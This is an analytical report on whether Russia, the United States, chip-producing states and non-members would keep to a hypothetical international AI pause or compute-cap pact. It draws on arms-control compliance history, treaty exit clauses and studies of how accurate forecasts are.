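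It is harder to judge whether Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) concludes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. It cites expensive renovations at a military virology institute in Sergiyev Posad, and annual declarations that have never mentioned the defence ministry's sites. Both would also fit a secretive defensive programme, and the rest of the evidence is classified.

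American findings have also changed over time, according to Christopher Ford's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), a review published by the State Department. In 2005 the United States judged that Russia had an offensive programme. In 2010 it saw no indication that Russian research had a forbidden purpose, and in 2020 it could not tell whether Russia had destroyed what it inherited. A reader without access to the intelligence can't tell whether Russia's behaviour changed or only the American assessment. In 2021 Russia's foreign ministry dismissed that year's compliance report as "information noise" without conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

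The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Ford writes that Russia began secretly developing the 9M729 cruise missile by about the mid-2000s and started flight tests in 2008. The United States confronted Russia in 2013, accused it publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, by which time Russia had deployed several battalions armed with the missile. American intelligence said that Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then over shorter distances from a mobile one, to disguise what it was.

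Russia said the 9M729 missile had a range of 480 kilometres and displayed what it described as the missile's launch canister. It also argued that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. NATO's members sided with the United States. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that a 9M729 had flown more than 1,200 kilometres to strike their country, which, if true, means Russia's figure was false.

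Two details of this case matter for AI. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so no foreign inspectors were visiting Russian missile sites when the project began. Six years passed between the first test and the public accusation, whereas the victim of a breakout in Gan's model of an AI pause has at most 12 months to respond.

Russia complied with most of the chemical weapons convention. By September 2017 it had destroyed its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes under international inspection. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in England with novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, later died after coming into contact with it. International experts confirmed what the poison was but did not say who had used it. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Putin must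 have authorised the attack. The United States also holds Russia responsible for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. The inspectors who verified the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile could not detect an amount as small as the few grams of novichok carried in a perfume bottle.

Russia was open about its disputes over conventional forces. In 2007 it announced that it was suspending the CFE Treaty, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe, although the treaty did not allow for suspension. It complained that NATO governments had not ratified a 1999 update, but they were waiting for Russia to keep its promises to withdraw troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia formally withdrew from the treaty in November 2023.

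The Open Skies Treaty let its members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. Russia shortened flights over Kaliningrad and refused to allow one over a military exercise in 2019. The other members knew immediately because Russia turned away their planes. Russia left the treaty in December 2021, a year after the United States.

Russia has both complied with New START and openly breached it. It reached the treaty's limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to Infostart's *Moszkva* (2026). It then refused to resume inspections after the pandemic, and suspended its participation in February 2023. Putin mainly blamed Western support for Ukraine. The foreign ministry also cited American missile defences, which it considered a material breach (Olugbode, *Russia, US No Longer Bound by Nuclear Arms Reduction Treaty*, 2026). Russia could have left lawfully on three months'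 notice, but the treaty had no provision for suspension.

Moscow said it would keep to the numerical limits, but Washington could not properly check this without inspections or data. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Washington did not take up the offer, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, which was not a breach by anyone. Six months later a source told the newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

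Even Ford, a severe critic of Moscow, wrote in 2020 that strategic nuclear arms were a "success story" in which Russia had so far complied consistently. He also describes how Washington suspected the Soviet Union in the 1980s of exceeding the limit on underground nuclear tests, until joint measurements showed that it had not been cheating.

Moscow has also corrected a treaty breach when it wanted another agreement. Its radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty, and Washington said it would sign no further strategic arms agreement until Moscow corrected the violation. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the breach in 1989, and dismantling had begun by 1991.

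### What Russia would gain from an AI pact, or from wrecking it

Russia's strongest motive to break a pact comes from the war in Ukraine. Both armies want drones that can find and hit a target after jamming has cut the link to their pilots. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes how Russia fields lethal automation on an industrial scale with smuggled components, though it is weak at developing AI from scratch. A promise to keep a person in control of every strike would greatly restrict these drones, but a cap on giant training runs would hardly affect them because their guidance software runs on a small onboard computer.

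Russia has openly opposed binding limits on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations on these weapons, with only Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that talks belong in a Geneva forum where any member can block a decision. This is evidence that Russia would stay out of a binding military clause rather than sign one and cheat. If it did sign, the clause would probably be too vague to restrict its drones.

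Russia's dependence on China could either restrain it or help China cheat. China and Hong Kong supplied 22% of Russia's imports of advanced AI parts in 2021 and 92% in 2024, To Vima reports. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* attributes less than 9% of the AI-related components it identified in Russian drone systems to China, and 57% of the processors to American firms. The two sources use different samples, and trade data record where a shipment came from, while CSIS looked at who made the part. American chips can reach Russia through Chinese territory, where Beijing is better placed than Washington to stop them.

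Russian developers rely on Chinese software too. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* finds that even the most sophisticated private institutions now build on it. If China joined a pact and meant to keep it, it could make a large Russian project very difficult.

Russia could host the data centres if China meant to cheat on a pact. Aris (2026), in *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub*, reports that the Kremlin wants to make Siberia, with its cold air and cheap hydropower, a centre for AI computing, and that China has already signed up as a customer. That business is not illicit today, but if Russia had not joined the pact, inspectors would have no right to enter those data centres. A site with 500,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the secret project that the Plan A forecasters imagined, would draw around 700 megawatts, more than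 a tenth of the capacity of the Krasnoyarsk dam. Satellite images would probably reveal it but could not show whose models it was training, so the pact would have to require that chips be counted as they left China.

Russia could also demand concessions for signing. It would lose little under a cap that held back the United States and China, since it has no frontier models to give up, but it might still refuse to sign without sanctions relief or legal access to chips. Russia has benefited from similar leverage before. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in November 2004, six months after the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia's emissions had collapsed with Soviet industry, so it met its target without effort, and it declined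 a new target for the period after 2012.

An AI pact could start without Russia, so Russia should get less for signing than it would if the pact depended on it. Suppose the pact is worth 100 to the other parties, and Russia staying out would raise the chance of failure by 5 percentage points. Russia's signature would then be worth 5 to them if it kept to the pact. If there were a 40% chance that Russia would sign and do the same damage anyway, its signature would be worth only 3. It would be better for the other parties to pay Russia in instalments, so that they could stop if it cheated.

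Russia might also sign for money rather than out of fear of AI, which would give forecasters less reason to expect it to comply. Its officials talk more about American dominance than about losing control of AI. In Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov links the new name to Washington's wish to win the AI race.

### Which promises could Russia usefully break?

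A state with few chips can still do damage with models that others have trained.

| Obligation in a hypothetical pact | Could Russia break it? | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people in control of weapons | Yes, with cheap chips | High on the battlefield |
| Refrain from AI-assisted cyberattacks | Yes, with foreign models | Moderate, and rising as models improve |
| Do not steal another party's model | Probably | Potentially the highest |
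| Do not host another state's hidden chips | Yes, if someone supplies them | Depends on the guest |
| Stay below 10²⁴ operations | Yes, within months | Low |
| Stay below the limit for frontier models | Not soon | High if it succeeded |

Russian hackers have already used foreign models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malicious software that used a Chinese open model, hosted on the American platform Hugging Face, to generate its commands. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. No pact forbade this, and the technique was fairly crude, but it did not require a Russian model.

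Theft would be more serious. Russian intelligence showed in the SolarWinds operation of 2020 that it could enter well-defended American networks and stay there for months. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, fills about one terabyte, which a connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer in 22 hours. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep unmonitored, have enough memory to run one copy. A thief with so few chips could use the model to plan cyberattacks or help design weapons, but could not run the many thousands of copies that a rapid AI research programme might need. The stolen model would become outdated if its owner kept improving the original, so a pact that slowed frontier development would keep it current for longer and make the theft more valuable.

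A secret Russian frontier project is much less plausible. Analysts say Russia can buy chips through China or its Central Asian neighbours, To Vima reports, but Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive, said "the crucial problem is buying them at scale." Many of the people who could run such a project have also left Russia. Another former industry insider estimated that 70–80% of the country's most talented AI workers were abroad, though that is an impression rather than a count.

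### Does the treaty record carry over to AI?

The 33% starting estimate already includes the ABM, INF and New START cases, so an analyst who raises it because Russia broke the INF Treaty counts the same breach twice. Only Russia's conduct under other agreements, such as the biological and chemical weapons conventions, is new evidence.

The 33% estimate also counts both open and hidden breaches. Only one of the three, the 9M729 missile, was clearly secret. One covert violation in 77 treaty-years implies a ten-year risk of about 12%. Including the Krasnoyarsk radar, which satellites could see but whose purpose Moscow misrepresented, raises the risk to 23%. Both figures are very imprecise because they rest on only one or two events.

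Ford argues that Moscow's compliance improved when relations with Washington were good and worsened when they were bad. If so, an AI pact would be most at risk during the crises it was meant for. The pattern fits Russia's open breaches well, since it abandoned its conventional and nuclear commitments as relations deteriorated, but it fits the covert ones less well. American reports found Russia's chemical declarations incomplete in 2003 and 2005, and the 9M729 missile project began at around the same time, years before relations reached their worst. Better relations would therefore be a reason to expect fewer suspensions, but not necessarily less secret work.

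Russia seems more likely to comply with an agreement when inspectors can find violations. It kept to limits on missiles in silos and destroyed tonnes of declared chemical weapons under inspection. It cheated, or probably cheated, on a biological weapons ban that had no inspectors, on a missile ban whose inspections had ended, and with quantities of poison too small to find. Under an AI pact, a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easier to find, like a missile silo, than a stolen model on a few disks, which is more like the poison. But governments may accept inspections mainly for limits they already intend to keep, so inspections may not be the only reason Russia complied when it did.

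The estimate also depends on Russia's motive to defect. The 9M729 missile gave Russia a weapon it wanted against its neighbours, and novichok let it attack people it regarded as traitors. Autonomous drones and cyberattacks now serve similar purposes. Russia has a much weaker military reason to carry out an enormous secret training run, because it could steal or download a model instead.

These considerations lead to very different estimates for different clauses. For a promise of human control over weapons, with no means of inspection, an analyst could reasonably double the odds of a breach within ten years, which raises the probability from 33% to 50%, and go higher if the war in Ukraine were still going on. For a secret frontier training run, if she keeps 33% as the chance that Moscow would want one and gives it a 5% chance of assembling the chips, the risk is under 2%. That 5% would rise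 considerably if the other parties had given Russia chips in exchange for signing.

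## Would the United States and other states keep to a pact?

When the United States has stopped keeping to an agreement, it has usually withdrawn openly, whereas Moscow has both withdrawn openly and run secret programmes. This record suggests that the United States would be more likely to leave an AI pact than to cheat on it.

### What Washington has left, and why

| Agreement | In force for the US | Senate approval | Main reasons given | How it left |
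|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Yes | New missile threats from other countries | Six months' notice |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Yes | Russia's banned missile; China was free to build the same kind | Six months' notice |
| Open Skies Treaty | 2002–2020 | Yes | Russian restrictions on flights | Six months' notice |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | No | Limits expired too soon and left out missiles | Reimposed sanctions |
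| Paris Agreement | 2016–2020, 2021–2026 | No | Cost to the American economy | One year's notice, twice |

Only the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal looks like defection. The deal had no exit clause, and international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits when Trump reimposed sanctions in 2018. The US government argued that the deal was a political commitment with no legal force. Iran began exceeding the limits about a year later.

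The six nuclear treaties behind the 33% starting estimate were in force for about 104 years combined. The United States left two of them early, the ABM and INF treaties. That is a rate of 1.9% a year, or about an 18% chance of leaving a given treaty within ten years. Because there were only two exits, the 90% confidence interval for the ten-year figure is wide, from about 3% to 46%.

The 33% figure rests on American accusations. Moscow has accused Washington of breaking the same three treaties, citing radars in Greenland and Britain, missile-defence launchers in Romania, and bombers and submarine launch tubes that it said the Americans had not properly converted. A Russian analyst who believed his own government would get about the same breach rate for the United States. The charges are not equally strong, because Russia deployed a banned missile and nobody has shown that the Romanian launchers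 ever held one.

The United States' reasons for leaving past agreements also matter. It said it left the INF and Open Skies treaties because Russia was violating them, a reason less likely to arise under an AI pact that China visibly kept. It left the ABM Treaty because other countries were acquiring missiles, and did not accuse Russia of a current breach. The equivalent under an AI pact would be a country outside the pact catching up while the members held back. The United States left the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement because a new president disliked what his predecessor had agreed to.

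The three treaties that the Senate approved lasted 19 to 31 years, while the two agreements it never voted on lasted two to five years at a time. Selection explains some of that difference. Presidents tend to avoid the Senate when they expect to lose there, so the unratified deals were controversial from the start. Ratification takes two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues, none of them Republican, asked Trump in September 2026 to negotiate a formal AI agreement with Xi, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) adds that they asked him to consider a mutual pause.

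A ten-year pact signed in 2027 would span the inaugurations of 2029 and 2033. If the United States had a 30% chance of leaving after each one, the chance that it left at all would be 1 − 0.7², or 51%. At 10% each, it would be 19%. Senate approval would not stop a president from leaving. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, and in 2020 the Trump administration gave notice that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty without first giving Congress the 120 days' warning required by law. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or a new law. Congress could pass the same rule for an AI pact, though no president has yet tested whether such a rule holds.

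### Could an American government cheat in secret?

American journalists and officials expose secret programmes, but they can take years to do it. The United States ratified the international ban on torture in 1994, but in August 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved waterboarding by reading the ban very narrowly. The CIA used the technique in secret prisons that The Washington Post revealed in November 2005. The National Security Agency began wiretapping Americans without warrants in 2001, and The New York Times reported it four years later, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Both delays are far longer than the 12-month response window in Gan's model.

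A large AI project would involve more people, many of them employees of private companies with no tradition of secrecy. If 1,000 people knew that a training run was illegal and each independently had a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 63%. With 100 people, the chance would be about 10%. An administration that wanted to cheat would therefore keep the project small, or tell most of the staff that it was legal.

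The United States might also convince itself that a pact allows what it wants to do. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the ABM Treaty allowed tests of space-based defences that earlier administrations had thought it prohibited. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and disagreed, Congress refused to pay for such tests, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the old reading in 1993. A president could similarly decide that improving an existing model does not count as a training run. Everyone would see what the United States was doing, and the dispute would be over whether the pact's text prohibited it.

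An American government could sign a pact in good faith and then find that it lacked the power to carry it out. Dodge and Hochberg expect courts to make American companies obey a treaty, but the Supreme Court held in 2008 that many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. A company could also sue the government for complying. In 1952 the court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law authorised it. Friedman raises the general problem of presidential power as an objection to Plan A, in which a president rapidly reorganises privately owned laboratories and data centres.

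These considerations suggest that the odds of the United States secretly violating a pact are lower than Russia's, perhaps half, and that the probability of it leaving the pact is high. The evidence for the estimate of secret violation is thin, because a successful secret breach would not appear in the record.

### What the leader stands to lose

A pause preserves the American lead, so the United States gains less than China from cheating on the pause, and a secret project would put that lead at risk if it were discovered. But the United States may still want a secret project as insurance against a Chinese one.

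The stronger temptation for the United States is to refuse a pact or leave it. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic put American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argued that tighter chip controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the models that such controls would protect. But a president who accepted the argument would regard a pause that froze the gap at seven months as giving up as much as 17 months of future lead. Friedman sees no easy bargain, because access to research and time to catch up would attract China but are the concessions Washington is least likely to make, and Beijing would see a deal that protected the American lead as containment.

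Trump's statements in late 2026 suggest that he would accept a mild pact. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to rein in AI (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*). Within days his government agreed to a dialogue with China. In November he said he did not "mind guardrails" but did not want rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

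Reports differ on how Trump worded his objection at the Shenzhen summit. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* give the phrase as "globalist regulation", but Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives it as "robust regulation". Opposition to "globalist" regulation would still allow a strict deal with Beijing alone, but opposition to "robust" regulation would rule out strict rules of any kind. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump told a reporter afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The low cap in the MIRI draft would surely not meet that condition.

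Bessent made a similar distinction, saying that the understanding on human control of military decisions had nothing to do with the technology race, in which the United States had to stay ahead. The Straits Times also reports that he expected further limits on Chinese access to chips. This administration would probably keep a promise that did not weaken the US position in the race, but its statements give much less reason to expect it to keep one that did.

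Chinese commentators say more about American motives than about American reliability. Xin Qiang of Fudan University, quoted in Global Times' *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, said that fear of being overtaken was shaping American AI policy. The clearest official statement on reliability is *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which China's foreign ministry published in 2023. It accused Washington of leaving treaties when they no longer suited it, and listed the US withdrawals from the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the Paris Agreement. Beijing has an obvious interest in compiling such a list, and the list doesn't estimate the chance of another withdrawal. But the withdrawals did happen, and a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for benefits early, before the next American election.

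### Agreed ways to end a pact

If a state is likely to leave a pact, negotiators can decide in advance how it would do so. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares conditions for loosening or ending a hypothetical cap on training computation signed by China and the NATO countries. He assumes that the signatories cannot physically halt one another's projects, so they keep to the cap mainly because a violation would damage their reputations.

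Finke looked at existing treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member may leave. He then judged seven possible conditions for fulfilment by four criteria. He ranks accuracy first, which is how well a condition tracks whether AI has become safe enough to develop further. Sovereignty is second and is how much freedom the condition leaves a state that changes its mind. Verifiability is third and is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Precedent is last and is how well similar terms have worked before.

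| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
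| Parties specify the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Most of these criteria for ending the pact can be gamed. Companies that expected a time limit to expire could prepare to speed up development the day after. Anyone who wanted the pact to continue could stage an AI incident. Progress on safety is the most accurate criterion, but nobody can yet specify how much progress would be enough.

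Finke therefore recommends a pact that lasts five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the pact by two years or let it end. A state could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have some time to respond if a non-party began building one. If no non-party could build one, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

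A lawful exit reduces defection by giving a government that has changed its mind an alternative to cheating. Suppose such a government values complying at 1, cheating in secret at 1.1, and leaving lawfully at 1.3. It will leave, and everyone will know that it has. Without a lawful exit, sanctions and lost reputation might cut the value of leaving openly to 0.9, and the government would cheat instead.

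But an easy exit can make the cap more likely to fail. If an exit clause cut the ten-year chance of a breach from 20% to 10% but added a 25% chance that a state would withdraw instead, the chance that the cap failed would rise from 20% to 35%. Forecasters who reported only the chance of a breach would still report an improvement.

The MIRI draft is much stricter. A departing state has to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own large clusters of AI chips, and the others may still act against it afterwards if it races for superintelligence. This protects the remaining members better than four months' notice would, but it also gives a government that wants to leave a strong reason to ignore the procedure. A future American president would have to dismantle the country's most valuable data centres to withdraw lawfully, so a president who would use Finke's clause might break the MIRI draft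 instead.

### States that make or host the chips

Some countries could seriously damage a pact without building any models. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and that two South Korean companies and an American one dominate the supply of memory that AI chips need. Taiwan makes most of the chips themselves, and Japan supplies essential chemicals and equipment.

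Taiwan's records matter most. Plan A's planners expect there to be 200 million H100-equivalents by 2029. If TSMC had made 90% of them and 1% of its output had gone unrecorded, 1.8 million would be missing, more than the planners' median estimate of what China could hide. Chips could go missing without the Taiwanese government's involvement. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese design company after a chip made by TSMC turned up inside a Huawei AI processor.

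A deliberate breach is less likely, because these countries depend on trade and most of them on American protection. Taiwan ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until 1988, when one of its scientists defected to the United States with evidence and the American government made Taiwan shut the programme down. South Korea disclosed in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a little uranium four years earlier, and said they had acted without the government's knowledge. China claims Taiwan as a province and would not sign a treaty alongside it, so Taiwan might have to accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear sites. ANI lists ten countries as signing an American-led declaration on technology supply chains in November 2026, including Japan, South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but not Taiwan or the Netherlands.

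The Gulf states matter because they host large data centres. The Emirates are building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is enough power for 3.6 million chips, seven times the stock of the secret project in Plan A. A host could rent capacity to a cheating member, or seize the machines in a crisis. The buildings would be visible to satellites, and American suppliers could cut off new chips, so a Gulf government would struggle to use the machines for long without a great power's help. If the host had not joined the pact, only the member renting its machines would be defecting.

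### Countries outside the pact

| Country or group | Could it defect? | What it could do from outside | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Yes, if they accepted duties | Supply a secret project | Very high, but gradual |
| Gulf states | Yes, if they joined | Host another country's project | High with a powerful customer |
| Britain and France | Yes | Build models with imported chips | Moderate |
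| India, Pakistan, Israel | Only if they joined | Build models and resist coercion | Low now, higher with more chips |
| North Korea | Only if it joined | Steal models and money | Low unless it steals a frontier model |

The MIRI team wants to turn non-parties into members. The coalition would share computing power with members, help poorer members with costs, deny chips to outsiders and keep outsiders' AI services out of its markets. Members' citizens could not fund or carry out banned research anywhere. The team expects outsiders' chip stocks to shrink as chips wear out, but that may not be enough on its own. If a country lost 10% of its chips each year while better methods cut the computation it needed to a third each year, its effective computing power would still multiply by 2.7 annually. The team thinks a country with few chips would take many years to overcome its disadvantage, though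 this depends on the research ban working.

It cites North Korea as a precedent, since the country left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and suffered crippling sanctions. North Korea gave notice in 1993, reversed it, and left in 2003, though many governments do not accept that the withdrawal was valid. The sanctions hurt the country but did not stop it from testing a bomb in 2006 and keeping its arsenal. AI chips may be easier to control. In 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, according to the FBI, which would buy roughly 48,000 H100s at that year's prices. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours, but North Korea would have to find someone willing to sell them.

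India is a worse precedent for the MIRI team. It never joined the non-proliferation treaty, tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and tested again in 1998. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on India within about three years, and in 2008 nuclear suppliers exempted India from their trade rules. Another government might conclude from this that the penalties for staying outside a pact would not last.

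The MIRI draft allows escalating action against any project that still moves towards superintelligence, even in countries that never signed. The measures range from sanctions and cyberattacks to seizing, disabling or, in extreme cases, destroying hardware. Friedman criticises a different proposal, Plan A, for treating other countries as "strategically convenient geography rather than sovereign actors", and warns that vulnerable data centres could invite pre-emptive attacks. His complaint about sovereignty applies at least as strongly to the MIRI draft, because a treaty cannot bind a country that has not consented to it, and the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

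The MIRI team would answer that one careless project anywhere could kill everyone, including the citizens of every member. If that is true, the case for self-defence is strong. But a government that doubted it would see a coalition claiming the right to attack its computers, and would have reason to scatter and hide them. Some members would probably leave the pact rather than help strike a data centre in a nuclear-armed country such as India.

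## How accurate are expert probabilities about what states will do?

Analysts rely on judgement when they double Russia's odds of a breach or halve America's. Nobody can test that judgement on AI pacts, which remain hypothetical, but researchers have scored hundreds of thousands of forecasts about other things governments might do. Some forecasters did very well, and others would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question.

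### How to score a probability

If an analyst gives a state a 20% chance of breaking a treaty and the state breaks it, she may have been wrong or just unlucky, so judging her accuracy requires many forecasts. Calibration is how closely her probabilities match how often the events occur. If she is well calibrated and gives each of fifty treaties a 20% chance of a breach, states should break about ten of them. Discrimination is how well she separates the treaties that states break from the ones they keep, by giving higher probabilities to the first group.

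The Brier score combines the two. It is the average of (*f* − *x*)² across all forecasts, where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and anyone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose three analysts assess the same ten treaties, and states later break two of them. Anna knows only the base rate, so she gives each treaty a 20% chance of being broken. Ben picks out four risky treaties, including the two that states later break, and gives each of the four a 50% chance and the rest 0%. Clara picks out the same four but is more confident that states will break them.

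| Analyst | Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% for four, 0% for six | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Clara | 90% for four, 10% for six | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Anna scores 0.16, as would anyone who knew only the base rate. Any forecaster's score is 0.16 plus their calibration error minus their discrimination. Clara discriminates between treaties as well as Ben does, but her overconfidence gives her a worse score than Anna, who doesn't distinguish between treaties at all. Dividing discrimination by 0.16 gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain, which is 38% for both Ben and Clara.

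### Political experts and tournament forecasters

From the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Most of the questions looked one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to do better than well-informed people from other fields, or than a simple extrapolation of past rates on questions such as whether a leader would lose office. They were also overconfident. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject the claim, often made in popular accounts, that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

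The same paper scores much longer forecasts that Tetlock had collected on the side. In 1988 and 1997, he asked small groups how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked how likely various borders were to change. The last forecast periods ended in 2022.

| Topic | Who forecast | Brier score | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
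| Nuclear proliferation | Specialists | 0.034 | 59% |
| Nuclear proliferation | Others | 0.057 | 30% |
| Border changes | Specialists | 0.097 | 26% |
| Border changes | Others | 0.092 | 30% |

Nuclear proliferation is fairly similar to defection, since it is rare and slow and depends on what a government wants and can get away with. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for everyone else. This gives some hope of telling likely cheats from unlikely ones, but only 15 specialists took part, they spent about a minute on each country, and all the positive cases came from three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Countries also counted as nuclear only if they were declared powers with a verified test, so nobody had to detect a secret programme. Expertise made no difference on questions about borders, so skill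 at forecasting one kind of slow change does not guarantee skill at forecasting another.

In 2011 an American intelligence research agency began a forecasting tournament among five university teams, which Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years, when volunteers answered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011. About 2,200 people took part in the first year. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to 45 minutes of training in probability, and some to teams whose members could argue and share news. For the second year, they also put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, called superforecasters, into teams of their own.

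The table gives second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of theirs.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Trained teams | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

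Training, teamwork and selection all made forecasts more accurate. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers every day. Waiting also improved accuracy, because much of the answer had already been reported in the news by the last week. Untrained individuals in the last week did as well as superforecasters in the first week. A government deciding whether to sign a ten-year pact has to rely on something like a first-week forecast, but made ten years ahead.

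*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, another paper from the project, covers more than 150,000 tournament forecasts by 743 participants and finds that the skilled forecasters stayed accurate over time. They tended to be clever, well informed about politics and open to changing their minds.

### Two opposite results from inside government

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) points out that most intelligence agencies don't score their forecasts, so they don't know how accurate they are. A Canadian unit is an exception. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts that the unit's analysts made about the Middle East between 2005 and 2011. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who knew only the base rate. The analysts were on the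 right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's original study.

The forecasters were also too cautious. Events they called 75% likely happened more often than that, and they were most cautious on questions that were difficult or important to ministers. Mandel and Barnes found they could remove most of the error by moving each forecast closer to 0% or 100%, for example from 25% to 10% and from 75% to 90%. They derived this correction from the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

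About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, usually because the analysts hadn't defined the event precisely enough. Mandel and Barnes left these out of the main results, but including them with partial marks raised the score only to 0.090.

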